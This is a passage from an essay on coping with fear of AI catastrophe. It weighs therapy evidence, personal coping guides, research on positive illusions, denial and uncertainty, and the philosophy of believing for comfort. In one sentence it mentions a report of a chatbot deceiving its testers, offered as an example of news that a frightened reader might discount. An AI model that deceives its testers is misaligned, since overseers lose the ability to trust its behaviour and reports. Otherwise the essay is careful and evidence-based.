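Being with other people helps Joan only if she can talk without first having to convince them she is right. Greenberg advises people whose friends don't share their beliefs to talk about the experience instead of the facts. Joan's sister may think the danger is nonsense, but she can sympathise with "I've been sleeping badly and I keep worrying about my daughter", probably more than with a lecture on AI alignment.

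### What the trials show

Researchers usually express the benefit of a treatment in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A benefit of 0.5 means the average treated person does better than about 69% of the comparison group.

Jacqueline A-Tjak and colleagues (2015) combined 39 randomised trials of ACT, with 1,821 patients with a wide range of mental and physical conditions. Nina Tauber and colleagues (2019) combined controlled trials of psychological treatments for fear of cancer returning. That fear is more comparable to fear of AI, because the danger is real, uncertain and potentially fatal, and no therapist can promise that it won't happen.

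| Treatment | Compared with | Benefit in standard deviations | Average treated person does better than |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, various conditions | a waiting list | 0.82 | 79% |
| ACT, various conditions | usual treatment | 0.64 | 74% |
| ACT, various conditions | a psychological placebo | 0.51 | 69% |
| Newer kinds of CBT, fear of cancer returning | control groups | 0.42 | 66% |
| Traditional CBT, fear of cancer returning | control groups | 0.24 | 59% |

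The newer kinds of CBT, which include acceptance-based methods, aim to change how patients respond to worry, while traditional CBT pays more attention to whether the worry is realistic. The difference between 0.42 and 0.24 is what we would expect if Greenberg is right, but it comes from comparing separate trials, which may have differed in other ways. A-Tjak and colleagues found no clear difference between ACT and established treatments such as CBT for patients in general.

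Two trials with patients who had advanced cancer suggest that the effect of CBT depends on what it teaches. Marc Serfaty and colleagues (2020) gave half of 230 depressed patients standard CBT as well as their usual care. It made a difference of less than one point on a 63-point depression scale, which could easily have been due to chance. Joseph Greer and colleagues (2012) tested a version designed for terminally ill patients with anxiety. It taught them to relax, pace themselves, and cope with fears that might be realistic. The benefit was large, with an effect size of 0.80, but the trial had only 40 patients and the comparison group was on a waiting list.

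There is also good evidence that people can recover from depression without examining their beliefs. In a 2016 trial by David Richards and colleagues, 440 adults with depression received either CBT or behavioural activation. A year later, both groups had an average score of 8.4 on a 27-point scale.

Trials on climate distress have been small. Nils Lindhe and colleagues (2023) assigned 60 people in Sweden to eight weeks of online CBT or a waiting list, and the treated group became less depressed and stressed. With about 30 people in each group, the margin of error is around half a standard deviation in either direction, so the true benefit could be anywhere from slight to very large. Jo describes research on treatments for any kind of AI anxiety as limited.

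Rethink Wellbeing, which runs online mental health programmes for people in the effective altruism movement, has reported gains of four to eight productive hours a week, or 10 to 20% of a 40-hour working week. This figure deserves much weight only if it comes from comparing participants with similar people who hadn't yet taken part, because people tend to sign up when they are doing badly. Someone who averages 25 productive hours a week and joins during a spell of 20 will probably gain about five hours just by returning to normal. People's own estimates of their productive hours may also rise because they feel better about their work.

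I would guess a good acceptance-based programme would help someone like Joan by a quarter to half a standard deviation. That would be worth having, but she would probably still be afraid some of the time.

### Ruby's "Slow Guide"

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (Ruby, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to live this way. Ruby had published shorter advice in 2022 but thought it didn't fully answer how to bear the expectation of losing everyone within a decade or two. Ruby compares that expectation to having a terminally ill relative, except that everyone is expected to die. The expectation was worse because Ruby had once hoped that technology would let people live for thousands of years, and had just become a parent.

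Ruby puts the chance that things will go well at perhaps 3 to 5%, so the advice is for someone far more pessimistic than Joan. The advice still rules out any comfort that depends on a false belief. Ruby thinks the world is in danger because too many people believe what is pleasant and convenient, and doesn't want to join them.

Since feelings will often be painful under this rule, Ruby distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing them.

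| Legitimate | Illegitimate |
|---|---|
| Making one's beliefs more accurate | Making one's beliefs less accurate |
| Changing the situation that causes the feeling | Shifting attention in a way that makes one worse at dealing with the situation |
| Remembering good things as well as the bad ones | Filling one's attention with distractions, as if the bad thing weren't true |

Gratitude journaling is a legitimate way to feel better, unlike drugs and addictive video games, because it draws a person's attention to good things without drawing it away from the bad.

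When no legitimate method is available, Ruby recommends making room for the feeling. Ruby calls this "Acceptance", as opposed to "Struggling", which is treating the feeling as an emergency that must end. Ruby thinks almost any emotion is tolerable and that people can feel several at once. Ruby still enjoys good meals and time with the baby, sometimes with a sense of doom in the background, and finds that the dread is more likely to fade when nobody fights it. The second step is to pursue whatever good things remain, just as you wouldn't burn your last $1,000 because a fire had destroyed the other $999,000.

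Ruby also notices a rarely mentioned temptation to become *more* pessimistic for comfort. Uncertainty is hard to bear, and bad news is less of a blow to someone who has already given up hope. Raising one's estimate from 95% to 100% for this reason would be as illegitimate as lowering it to 50%. Depression can also make people more pessimistic, so Ruby tries especially hard to keep predictions accurate while depressed.

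The guide is based on Ruby's own experience, and Ruby doesn't claim to have tested it on anyone else. Its claim that almost any emotion is tolerable could be dangerous for someone who is suicidal, although Ruby says in a footnote that a person at risk of serious self-harm is not okay. Ruby recommends exposure and response prevention for anyone who can't think about anything but doom.

One reader thought the guide resembled OCD because it worked so hard to keep doom in view. The reader suggested an exposure exercise: Ruby would spend one to five minutes privately imagining that the chance of doom was close to zero. This wouldn't break Ruby's rules, since people don't have to believe what they imagine. If the exercise felt unbearable, Ruby might be holding on to the belief in doom for reasons other than the evidence.

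### Yudkowsky's decision to stay sane

In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky describes how he copes and warns that his methods probably won't work for others. As a writer, he regards going mad as the world ends as a cliché he would be embarrassed to give to a character. He also reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him. In his view, people who dwell on their own despair make themselves the subject of a story that is about everyone.

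Yudkowsky's third method is simply to decide to stay sane. He thinks people often behave badly under stress because they expect to, and that the expectation works like an instruction. He compares this to getting out of bed by picturing himself doing so a few seconds later and treating the picture as a plan, even though it feels like a prediction.

He insists that this doesn't mean believing something because it is useful. If someone asked Joan to bet on whether she would have a breakdown next year, she should give honest odds based on what she knows about her past. She can still refuse to plan for a breakdown, or to tell herself that one would be the natural response to the next forecast.

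Yudkowsky's advice is about dramatic or self-defeating behaviour. He doesn't claim that a decision can remove all suffering, and says that someone with a problem in their brain chemistry may need medication. Kaj Sotala commented that the post missed a different difficulty, which is that people whose sense of meaning depended on leaving a mark on the world may not know what a sane response would be. Another reader, who had ordinary anxiety without any drama, found nothing in the post that helped.

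### Is looking away a kind of disbelief?

Joan could also feel better by refusing to think about AI. She would still say 20% if anyone asked, but she would change the subject, skip the articles and keep busy.

Blocking out thoughts of a feared event might work better than therapists once assumed. Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson (2023) asked 120 people in 16 countries to list events they feared. Over three days, half of them practised blocking out thoughts of these events when they saw a reminder, while the others practised with neutral events. The fears became less vivid and less upsetting, and some of the benefits to mental health were still there three months later.

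Ruby objects that a person who never thinks about doom may be no better off than someone who doesn't believe in it. One of Joan's neighbours might think AI is harmless, while another thinks it may kill everyone but never lets himself dwell on it. Neither writes to a politician, asks a candidate about AI, or reconsiders a job offer from an AI company. If the second man's belief never affects what he does, it is hard to see how being right benefits him.

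For this reason, Ruby rejects any approach that consists of trying not to think about the danger, including Sarah's deliberate denial outside work.

One reply is that paying attention to something is only worthwhile if it might change a decision. Fritz describes someone who has just read a book about historical atrocities and can distract themselves from their sadness without forgetting anything they learned. Staying sad would help no one, and the person's beliefs remain accurate. A lack of anxiety also doesn't show a lack of love. If a drug removed all your anxiety while you waited for news of a relative's surgery, you would care about the relative just as much.

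I think this reply is mostly right, and Ruby almost concedes it. In the list, Ruby objects to shifting one's attention only if this makes one worse at dealing with the situation. Suppose Joan sets aside two hours every three months to read a careful summary of AI news and review her savings, her donations and what she could ask of her representatives. The rest of the time, she tries not to think about it. This takes eight hours a year, compared with almost 490 for her forty daily checks, and she will probably make better decisions. Unlike a disbeliever, she still uses the belief whenever it matters.

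People can't always tell in advance when AI will matter to a decision. If Joan never thinks about AI between reviews, she may not notice that a local election or her daughter's choice of degree has anything to do with it. Avoiding the subject can also leave people less informed. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks, their wellbeing rose by only about 0.09 standard deviations, and they knew less about current news. Joan could reduce the problem by asking her sister to tell her about anything urgent and by bringing her review forward before any large decision.

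Ruby's worry also has a collective version. One person's attention makes almost no difference, but if everyone looked away for that reason, nobody would demand safer AI. Ruby thinks most people spend far too little time looking at the danger, and has chosen to look too much, accepting that this will hurt a bit. But politicians respond to votes, letters and protests, regardless of how much dread came before them. Ruby's extra attention therefore does the rest of the world little good unless it leads to something like an essay or a campaign.

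So Joan doesn't have to keep looking in order to be honest with herself. She should be more suspicious if she cancels her quarterly reviews, or puts off a decision because making it would mean thinking about AI.

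## Do comforting beliefs make people happier?

Comforting beliefs probably make people slightly happier on average, at least until something contradicts them. People who overrate themselves tend to be a little more content, and cancer survivors with an optimistic view of their illness report a better quality of life. But Britons who kept overestimating their future finances were less satisfied with their lives than those who predicted them accurately, and heart patients who deny that anything is wrong take longer to get to hospital. Nobody seems to have tested whether a comforting belief about AI makes people happier.

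### How people relax their standards

Joan can't get from 20% to 2% just by wanting to, but she can change how she treats the evidence, perhaps without noticing.

Joan might hold welcome evidence to a lower standard. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich observed that people tend to ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they don't. If Joan reads that a chatbot failed a children's puzzle, she concludes that AI is overrated. If she reads that a chatbot deceived its testers, she asks who ran the test and who paid for it, which are good questions that she asks only about bad news.

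Peter Ditto and David Lopez demonstrated this habit in 1992 with a fake medical test. Students dipped a strip of paper in their saliva to check for an enzyme deficiency, and the strip never changed colour. Some students thought this meant they were healthy, while others thought it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited about 30 seconds longer before accepting the result and were much more likely to repeat the test.

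Joan might also stop looking once she feels better. Suppose only one in four articles about AI risk is reassuring, and she keeps reading until she finds one. She has a 94% chance of finding one within ten articles, so she learns almost nothing about AI when she does.

Someone who fears AI catastrophe could also comfort herself by choosing the most reassuring expert. She could remember that Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 and forget that Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. She might also forget that Erdil's estimate is about when such AI will arrive, and that it could still be dangerous if it came in 2040.

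Finally, Joan could explain the fear away by deciding that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, or that people who fear AI are really reliving a bad childhood, as Valentine suggests. Either explanation might be partly true. They are attractive because they also let her dismiss any future warning, whatever the evidence for it, as more advertising or more trauma.

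### Positive illusions

For much of the 20th century, most psychologists thought that a healthy mind sees the world accurately. Taylor and Brown (1988), in *Illusion and Well-Being*, argued that ordinary people think too highly of themselves, overestimate their control over events, and are too optimistic about their future. Taylor and Brown thought these illusions help people to be happy, care about others and work productively, especially when something threatens them.

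Taylor and Brown had plenty of evidence that positive illusions are common. Most people rate themselves as better than average, which can't be true of most people for every trait. Students in one experiment described themselves more favourably than observers did, and gamblers feel more in control if they throw the dice themselves. None of this shows that the illusions make anyone happier. When critics attacked this evidence, Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well-Being Revisited* (1994) that it was only meant to show how common the illusions are, and that they had argued for the benefits elsewhere in the original paper.

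The evidence for those benefits had a weakness. Most studies ask people to rate both themselves and their own wellbeing, as the psychology blog Replication Index points out. Someone who gives rosy answers to every question will then seem both deluded and happy, even if they are neither.

Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues addressed this problem in a meta-analysis of research on self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. They separately examined studies that compared people's opinions of themselves with an outside standard and studies in which somebody else judged how well the person was doing. "Adjustment" here includes good mood, life satisfaction and freedom from depression.

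| Evidence | Studies | Link between self-enhancement and adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| People rated their own adjustment | 237 | .18 |
| Same, but only studies that checked self-views against an outside standard | 25 | .20 |
| Other people rated their adjustment | 29 | .12 |
| Mental health experts rated their adjustment | 6 | .25 |
| Later adjustment, allowing for earlier adjustment | 10 | .14 |
| People in adverse circumstances, such as physical illness | 19 | .16 |

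So people's habit of giving rosy answers doesn't fully explain the link, though the link is weak. With a correlation of .18, about 56% of people with above-average self-enhancement would also have above-average adjustment. The studies that followed people over time provide the best evidence about causes, but they had only 1,432 participants in total. Dufner and colleagues also left out samples of psychiatric patients, so the results may not apply to someone whose fear has become a disorder.

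It is also unclear whether the error itself makes people happier. Suppose two women think they are brilliant at reasoning, and only one of them is right. If thinking well of oneself is pleasant, both will enjoy it equally. A researcher who measures overconfidence by subtracting ability from self-opinion will still find that overconfident people are happier, because a higher self-opinion raises the overconfidence score.

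Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) separated these possibilities in *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, using tests of reasoning and vocabulary with 2,823 people in five studies. On most measures, people with more favourable views of themselves were better adjusted, whether or not those views were accurate. They found little support for the idea that accuracy helps, or for the popular view that a *slight* illusion is best. If beliefs about AI work the same way, Joan would feel just as good reaching 2% by finding a real flaw in the argument as by fooling herself.

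Illusions can also do harm over time. Bower's *Self-illusions come back to bite students* describes a study of 508 American undergraduates, most of whom were interviewed every year until graduation. Those who had expected much better grades than their school records justified lost self-esteem and interest in their studies each year. Taylor responded that moderate self-enhancement could still be useful, especially for motivation. But students get grades several times a year, and illusions about things without such regular feedback might last longer.

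### Eighteen years of financial forecasts

Beliefs about money are a better comparison for beliefs about AI than self-esteem is, because they involve forecasts. Every year from 1991, a large British survey asked people whether they were financially better or worse off than a year earlier, and whether they expected to be better or worse off a year later. *Neither an Optimist Nor a Pessimist Be* (de Meza and Dawson, 2020) used the answers of 1,601 people who took part in all 18 rounds. It compared each person's average forecast with what that person later reported, and then with their average distress and life satisfaction.

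Realists did best. The table shows the predicted differences for someone whose finances stayed about the same on average.

| Forecast every year | Distress, compared with a realist | Life satisfaction, compared with a realist |
|---|---|---|
| "Better off" | 11.8% higher | 13.5% lower |
| "Worse off" | 37.2% higher | 21.8% lower |

These are the most extreme forecasters possible, and most people's errors will have been much smaller. By de Meza and Dawson's equation, distress was lowest for people who were slightly too optimistic, but they scored less than 0.2 points better than perfectly accurate people on a 36-point scale.

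The pattern remained after adjustment for income, health habits such as smoking, and personality, including neuroticism. It may still not be causal, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to 18 years of optimism. The comparison also holds people's actual finances constant, so it would not capture any benefit from optimism helping some of them earn more.

de Meza and Dawson offer two explanations for why error might hurt. Optimists enjoy looking forward to good things but are repeatedly disappointed, while pessimists are relieved when the worst doesn't happen but spend the year dreading it. Both groups also make worse plans, such as saving too little or turning down good opportunities. How much of this applies to AI depends on how often a wrong belief would disappoint Joan, and on what she would do differently because of it.

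### Are depressed people more realistic?

If comforting illusions keep people happy, people without them might be sadder but see the world more accurately, an idea psychologists call depressive realism. It would suggest that the gloomiest people in the debate about AI see the danger most clearly.

The idea comes from an experiment that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. *Mediating Role of Activity Level in the Depressive Realism Effect* describes how students could press a button to try to turn on a light that came on regardless of what they did. Mildly depressed students were better at noticing that they had no control, while the others overestimated their control. Taylor and Brown relied on this and similar findings, although they acknowledged exceptions.

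In 2022 Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues tested again whether depressed people are more realistic, using about 380 participants, according to Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic*. Participants had 40 chances to press a button and then estimated how much control they had over a light. Among students, depression made little difference. Among participants from an online panel, those with more depressive symptoms overestimated their control more, the opposite of the original result. Depression made no difference to how well people predicted their own scores on an intelligence test.

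*Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* did find the effect. Participants with few depressive symptoms rated their control at 14.9 on average when the correct answer was zero, while those with more symptoms rated it at 1.2. The difference was barely statistically significant. According to *Moderately More Than You Wanted To Know*, an overview on LessWrong, the effect tends to look weaker in more natural settings.

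A study of everyday forecasts is more relevant to Joan than button-pressing, which has little to do with forecasting. *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Joseph Maffly-Kipp and colleagues asked 372 adults to estimate the chances of 40 ordinary events in the coming month, such as getting a headache or receiving a gift. They asked again one and two months later, and also asked which events had happened. The least depressed people expected too many good events, and the most depressed expected too few. Depressed people were also less accurate about bad events, though they didn't always overestimate them.

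So neither group was realistic. If Joan is depressed and her neighbour is cheerful, neither has reason to think that their mood gives them special insight.

### Denial in serious illness

Someone with a serious illness can deny the diagnosis, accept it but deny that it is dangerous, or know that it is dangerous and feel nothing. Researchers have used the word "denial" for all of these, which is partly why their results differ. Estimates of how many cancer patients deny their diagnosis range from 4% to 47%.

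Research on heart disease suggests that denial can help at first and do harm later. Joel Levine and colleagues (1987) found that men who scored high on denial spent fewer days in intensive care and had fewer signs of heart trouble while in hospital. But over the following year, they followed medical advice less closely and spent more days back in hospital. Denial is most dangerous before treatment starts. Patients with blocked coronary arteries who score high on denial are more likely to take over two hours to reach an emergency department after their chest pain begins.

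Other results are harder to summarise. In *Different types of denial account for short and long term recovery*, Bar-On interviewed 89 Israeli men four times in the six months after a first heart attack, and concluded that different kinds of denial matter for early and later recovery. *Effect of denial on cardiac health and psychological assessment*, a study of 204 men with heart disease, concluded that denial can raise or lower a patient's risk. It also found that denial hid the relationship between disease and mood, so a patient who reports feeling fine may be both in denial and seriously ill.

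The results for cancer are more favourable to denial. Vos (2009), in *Denial and quality of life in lung cancer patients*, studied patients over several months and found that those whose denial was moderate or increasing tended to report less anxiety and depression than those who denied little.

de Rooij, Thong and colleagues (2018), in *Optimistic, realistic, and pessimistic illness perceptions, quality of life and survival*, looked at 2,457 cancer survivors. Compared with realists, optimists had a better quality of life and a 28% lower death rate, even though their optimism could seem unrealistic given their prognosis. Pessimists had a 52% higher death rate. It would be a mistake to conclude that optimism kept people alive, because patients can often feel how ill they are, and the sickest have most reason for pessimism.

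Similar doubts apply to research on HIV. Taylor et al. (2003) argue that falsely positive views of one's illness can promote health and long life. In a 1994 study by Geoffrey Reed, Taylor and colleagues, men with AIDS who scored high on "realistic acceptance" died about nine months earlier than those who scored low. But the high scorers may have been more accepting because they were already closer to death.

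The heart and lung results may differ because denial does most harm when there is something useful to do. A man with chest pain who calls an ambulance may save his own life. In 2009 most people with advanced lung cancer could do much less to change the outcome, so thinking less about the disease would do them less harm.

### What carries over to AI

Joan is more like the lung cancer patient in that she has very little influence over whether AI kills everyone, so a false belief that AI is harmless would barely change the danger. But it could still lead her to ignore the threat to her job, or to encourage her daughter to train for work that is about to disappear.

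Taylor later considered how people with illusions still make sensible decisions. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) found that people became more realistic while weighing up a decision, and that their illusions returned once they had decided and begun planning how to carry it out. If Joan is like that, she might be too cheerful most of the time and still think clearly when she reviews her savings. But the experiments concerned people's views of themselves and their own lives, and a person who believes that AI is harmless may never see that there is a decision to make.

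Most of the research on positive illusions also concerns beliefs that have benefits beyond relieving fear. Thinking well of themselves might help people apply for better jobs or talk to strangers at a party. Believing that AI is safe would mainly remove a source of dread, so its benefit should depend on how much dread a person feels. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but sleeps well has little to gain.

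The biggest difference is how often people find out they were wrong. They learn every year whether they are better off financially. If Joan lowers her estimate to 2% and no catastrophe comes, she will probably never learn that 20% was more accurate. If a catastrophe does come, she may not live long after finding out. A false belief that AI won't kill everyone could therefore be more comfortable than a false belief about money, because the person who holds it might never see the evidence against it.

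Whether a comforting belief makes someone happier depends on how easily events can refute it. Someone who believed in 2024 that catastrophe was unlikely because AI couldn't do anything really difficult has since watched it move on to research mathematics, and may have had to find a new reason to be calm every few months. If she believes instead that powerful AI will turn out to be kind, very little news can refute her. This belief should comfort her for longer, but for the same reason she is less likely to discover if it is wrong.

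People may also find it harder to deceive themselves about a danger that seems close. In one study, 123 people estimated their risk of various misfortunes and then received new information. Those tested outside the Covid-19 pandemic revised their estimates more readily after good news than after bad, but this bias faded among those tested during the pandemic. People who expect an AI catastrophe within a few years most want comfort, but they may be the least able to get it by deceiving themselves.

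### The comfort of certain doom

A person can also relax their standards for evidence that disaster is coming. Suppose Joan raises her estimate from 20% to 100%. She may accept any alarming article without checking it, stop reading once she finds one that confirms her fear, and trust whichever expert is gloomiest. She may also dismiss optimists as all either paid by AI companies or too frightened to look at the evidence.

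Psychologists use the term cognitive immunisation for dismissing or reinterpreting contrary evidence to protect a belief, and some research on it concerns gloomy beliefs. PsyPost's *Persistent depression linked to resistance in processing positive information about treatment* describes a study by Tobias Kube and colleagues, who tested whether people with long-lasting depression revise their expectations less after good news. In Maffly-Kipp's study, depressed people became more hopeful after something good happened, but they often reversed the change by the following month. Their revised expectations about bad events were more stable.

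Believing that doom is certain can be comforting, partly because it ends uncertainty, which many people find harder to bear than bad news. In a 2016 experiment by Archy de Berker and colleagues, 45 volunteers played a computer game in which they turned over rocks and received a painful electric shock if there was a snake underneath. They were most stressed when the chance of a shock was 50%, and less stressed when they knew one was coming.

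The same thing can happen with much larger misfortunes. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2009) followed patients whose bowel surgery left them with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. Those with a permanent colostomy became more satisfied with their lives over the next six months, but those who might later have it reversed did not. Sandi Wiggins and colleagues (1992) studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited brain disorder. A year later, those who had learned they probably had the gene were less depressed than those who had declined the test or received an inconclusive result.

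Some people find uncertainty much harder to tolerate than others. Psychologists measure this trait, called intolerance of uncertainty, by asking people how much they agree that, for example, uncertainty keeps them from living a full life. In a 2011 meta-analysis, Amelia Gentes and Ayelet Ruscio found that it had correlations of about .5 or higher with symptoms of generalised anxiety, depression and OCD. These correlations are much stronger than the link between AI anxiety and general anxiety in Germany, but anxious people may find everything harder to tolerate, including uncertainty.

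Certainty about extinction might not bring the same relief. The colostomy patients could adapt because they had lives to get on with, and people who carry the Huntington's gene usually have years of health ahead and can hope that their families will outlive them. If Joan's estimate of the chance of extinction rises from 20% to 100%, she stops wondering what will happen to her daughter because she is sure it will be terrible. That would relieve some people and make others feel much worse.

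Pessimism also softens bad news, as Ruby noticed in *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, and there is some evidence for this. *The asymmetric effect of expectations on subjective well-being* (2015) used data from a long-running British survey and found that people's wellbeing fell sharply when things turned out worse than they had expected. *Asymmetric affective forecasting errors and their correlation with subjective well-being* reports a similar drop among people who had overestimated how satisfied they would be with their lives, but no gain among those who had underestimated it. So people who expect little avoid disappointment, but they may not get much pleasure when things turn out better than they expected.

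Pessimists also have to live with their expectation in the meantime. In an experiment that de Meza and Dawson discuss, students predicted an exam result just before seeing it, and pessimism seemed the better policy. But these students had only moments to dread the result, while the British pessimists, who were the least happy people in the survey, had up to 18 years. Someone who decides in 2026 that AI will kill everyone by 2035 is more like the British pessimists than the students.

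Believing that a disaster was inevitable can help people cope afterwards. Bayen and Schaper (2026) note that thoughts such as "It was bound to happen" can regulate people's emotions about events in their own lives. Joan might get some of this relief in advance, because if nobody can prevent the catastrophe, she needn't feel guilty for not trying. But people with more depressive symptoms also tend to see bad events as more inevitable, so the thought may be a sign of low mood even if it also helps relieve it.

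Finally, believing in doom can give people an excuse to avoid their own problems. One forum member pointed out that many people blame the world's problems on large forces, such as capitalism or the decline of civilisation, while neglecting their own bills and dishes. The end of the world is an even better excuse, because it makes every other problem look small. If Joan has been avoiding a painful conversation with her sister, she may be relieved to think that it no longer matters. But her original estimate implies a four-in-five chance of no catastrophe, in which case she will still need to have the conversation, and the delay will have made it harder.

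People can learn to tolerate uncertainty. In a 2000 trial, Robert Ladouceur and colleagues gave 26 patients with generalised anxiety disorder CBT that focused on this skill. After treatment, 77% no longer met the criteria for the disorder, and nobody had to persuade them that their worries would come to nothing or that the worst was sure to happen. The trial was small, though, and the patients worried about ordinary things like money and health.

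## Is it justified to lower one's standards of evidence to suffer less?

Lowering one's standards of evidence to suffer less is hard to justify for anyone whose decisions could affect the danger. It is easier to justify for someone who is suffering badly and has almost no influence, though that person can often feel better without misjudging the evidence. Some philosophers hold that suffering is never a reason to believe anything. Others think it can be, but they still have to weigh it against the harm a mistaken belief could do.

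### Four different acts

Suppose Joan tells her sister that she has stopped being so strict with herself about AI. She could mean any of four things.

| What Joan does | Example | When it is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Asks less evidence of comforting claims than of grim ones | She accepts a hopeful article at once but checks the sources of a frightening one | Always |
| Ends an inquiry that changes no decision | She cancels a newsletter about AI risk | If she would have kept reading after worse news |
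| Defers to others | She adopts the average estimate of a panel of forecasters | If she chose the panel for its answer |
| Acts as if the future were safe | She books a holiday for next summer | If she comes to treat her plans as evidence |

A double standard for evidence can change an estimate greatly, even if nobody says anything false. Suppose Joan starts with a 20% estimate of catastrophe, or odds of 1:4. She then hears five pieces of good news about AI, each of which should halve her odds, and five pieces of bad news, each of which should double them. Her estimate should still be 20%. If she accepts all the good news but finds reasons to dismiss three of the bad items, her odds fall to 1:32, or about 3%.

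A bookkeeper who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 20% can cancel a newsletter about it without changing her estimate. If she would keep the same job, savings and vote whether the true figure was 5% or 40%, a more accurate estimate has no practical use for her. If she can't judge technical arguments about AI, it is also reasonable for her to defer to experts, provided she chooses them for their knowledge or their record before she finds out what they think.

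Philosophers sometimes call the fourth act "acceptance", which means taking something for granted when making plans, without necessarily believing it. If the risk of catastrophe is 20% over ten years at a constant rate, there is about a 98% chance that none will happen before next summer, so Joan can book the holiday without deceiving herself.

Much of what frightened people want from "lower standards" may be available through the last three acts. The philosophical dispute is about the first.

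### Clifford's shipowner

The classic argument against believing for comfort is in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Clifford. In his example, a shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. His doubts about the ship make him unhappy, and an overhaul would be expensive. So he reminds himself that it has survived many voyages, trusts in Providence, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship leaves, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

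Clifford builds his conclusion in five steps:

1. The owner is guilty of the deaths, however sincere he was, because he had no right to believe on the evidence he had.
2. He would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because what matters is how he came by the belief.
3. The belief was wrong as well as the action. He could in theory have believed the ship was sound and had it inspected anyway, but someone who already believes a thing, or wants to, can't investigate it fairly.
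4. No belief is entirely private. A belief that affects nothing today may guide an action later, and the habit of believing for comfort makes people credulous and their neighbours careless about telling them the truth.
5. It is therefore "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe something on insufficient evidence.

The first three steps are persuasive, and the owner is uncomfortably like Joan in that he pushed away a doubt because it made him miserable. But he also had passengers who relied on him and the power to have the hull inspected. Joan is more like a passenger who hears halfway across that the ship may be unsound. She can't repair it, and if she persuades herself that it is sound so that she can sleep, it is hard to say whom she has wronged.

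The fourth step must extend the argument from shipowners to passengers. Clifford compares credulity to theft. Stealing a coin may not harm its owner, but it makes the thief dishonest, and a society of thieves can't last. This is a claim about how habits spread, and he gives no evidence for it. Joan could plausibly be a strict bookkeeper and a very indulgent judge of her daughter's singing. But beliefs about AI are harder to keep separate, because the same articles bear on both extinction and her job.

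Clifford's rule applies to frightening beliefs as well as comforting ones. He imagines a busy man who says he has no time for the long study that would make him a competent judge. "Then he should have no time to believe," Clifford replies. Someone who adopted a high p(doom) from a podcast would also break this rule. Clifford does allow people to act on probabilities when the evidence doesn't justify belief, so Joan can take precautions against a catastrophe without being convinced that one is coming.

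### Is relief the wrong kind of reason?

Clifford objects that believing for comfort does harm. Many evidentialists, who hold that only evidence can justify a belief, would object even if it harmed nobody. In *The Wrong Kind of Reason* (2005), the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi argues that two different sets of considerations can count in favour of an attitude, but that only one is the proper kind of reason for it. The blog post *Constitutive and Extrinsic Reasons* (2005) illustrates her distinction with an offer of a million dollars to believe that grass is blue. The money makes the belief worth having but has no bearing on whether grass is blue.

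Applied to Joan, the argument is that a reason to believe AI is safe must bear on whether AI is safe, and her insomnia doesn't. So her insomnia is no reason to believe AI is safe, though it may be a good reason for her to wish she believed it, or to see a therapist.

Pragmatists about belief reject the first premise. *Equal treatment for belief* (Rinard, 2018) proposes that people should answer "What should I believe?" the same way as "What should I do?" If they should do whatever has the best expected results, they should also believe whatever has the best expected results. Usually that means following the evidence, because true beliefs help people get to the shops and buy the right insurance. But Rinard describes a patient who is much more likely to recover if she believes, against the evidence, that she will. Evidentialists would have to say that she should be pessimistic, even though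 this makes her less likely to recover.

Evidentialists can soften this by saying that the patient should *try* to believe she will recover, even though she should not believe it. Rinard answers with a story in which hundreds of miners are trapped with their captain in each of two mines. An eccentric billionaire will rescue the people in a mine only if its captain believes that the number of stars is even. Both captains try to believe it, but only one succeeds. Everyone in his mine is saved, and the other captain's miners die. On the softened view, the captain who failed did everything he should have done, and the one who succeeded ended up with a belief he shouldn't have. Rinard thinks these verdicts should be reversed.

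The best evidentialist reply is probably that we can admire the first captain for what he achieved and still say that his belief about the stars was unjustified. We judge other attitudes the same way. If someone pays you not to enjoy a funny joke, the joke still merits amusement. Singh's *Evidentialism Doesn’t Make an Exception for Belief* gives roughly this answer to Rinard's charge that evidentialists treat belief as a special case. Each attitude has its own right kind of reason, and for belief that is evidence.

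Berker (2018), in *A Combinatorial Argument against Practical Reasons for Belief*, argues that practical reasons and evidence combine differently. Joan may pick either of two equally good holidays, but when the evidence for and against a claim is equally strong, she should suspend judgement rather than pick a side. Reasons that combine so differently seem hard to add into a single total. A pragmatist could reply that picking beliefs at random usually leads to trouble, which would explain the difference without a separate kind of reason.

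Other pragmatists accept for the sake of argument that truth is the standard for belief, and that a false belief is therefore defective as a belief. They argue that someone still has to explain why people should never accept that defect for the sake of something else. Similarly, a person who breaks the speed limit on the way to hospital is driving incorrectly but may have good reason to do so.

Rinard, a former evidentialist, thinks neither side has an argument that should persuade the other. Joan may not need them to settle the dispute. Both sides can agree that a belief adopted for comfort would be badly supported, and that relief can be a reason to *do* things that happen to change one's beliefs. She still has to find out whether she could change her beliefs for comfort, and whether doing so would be worth it.

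### Can anyone decide to be comforted?

The American philosopher William James, the best-known defender of believing beyond the evidence, admitted that people can't believe something just by deciding to. In his lecture *The Will to Believe* (1896), he pointed out that nobody can choose to believe that Abraham Lincoln never existed, or that two one-dollar bills add up to a hundred dollars.

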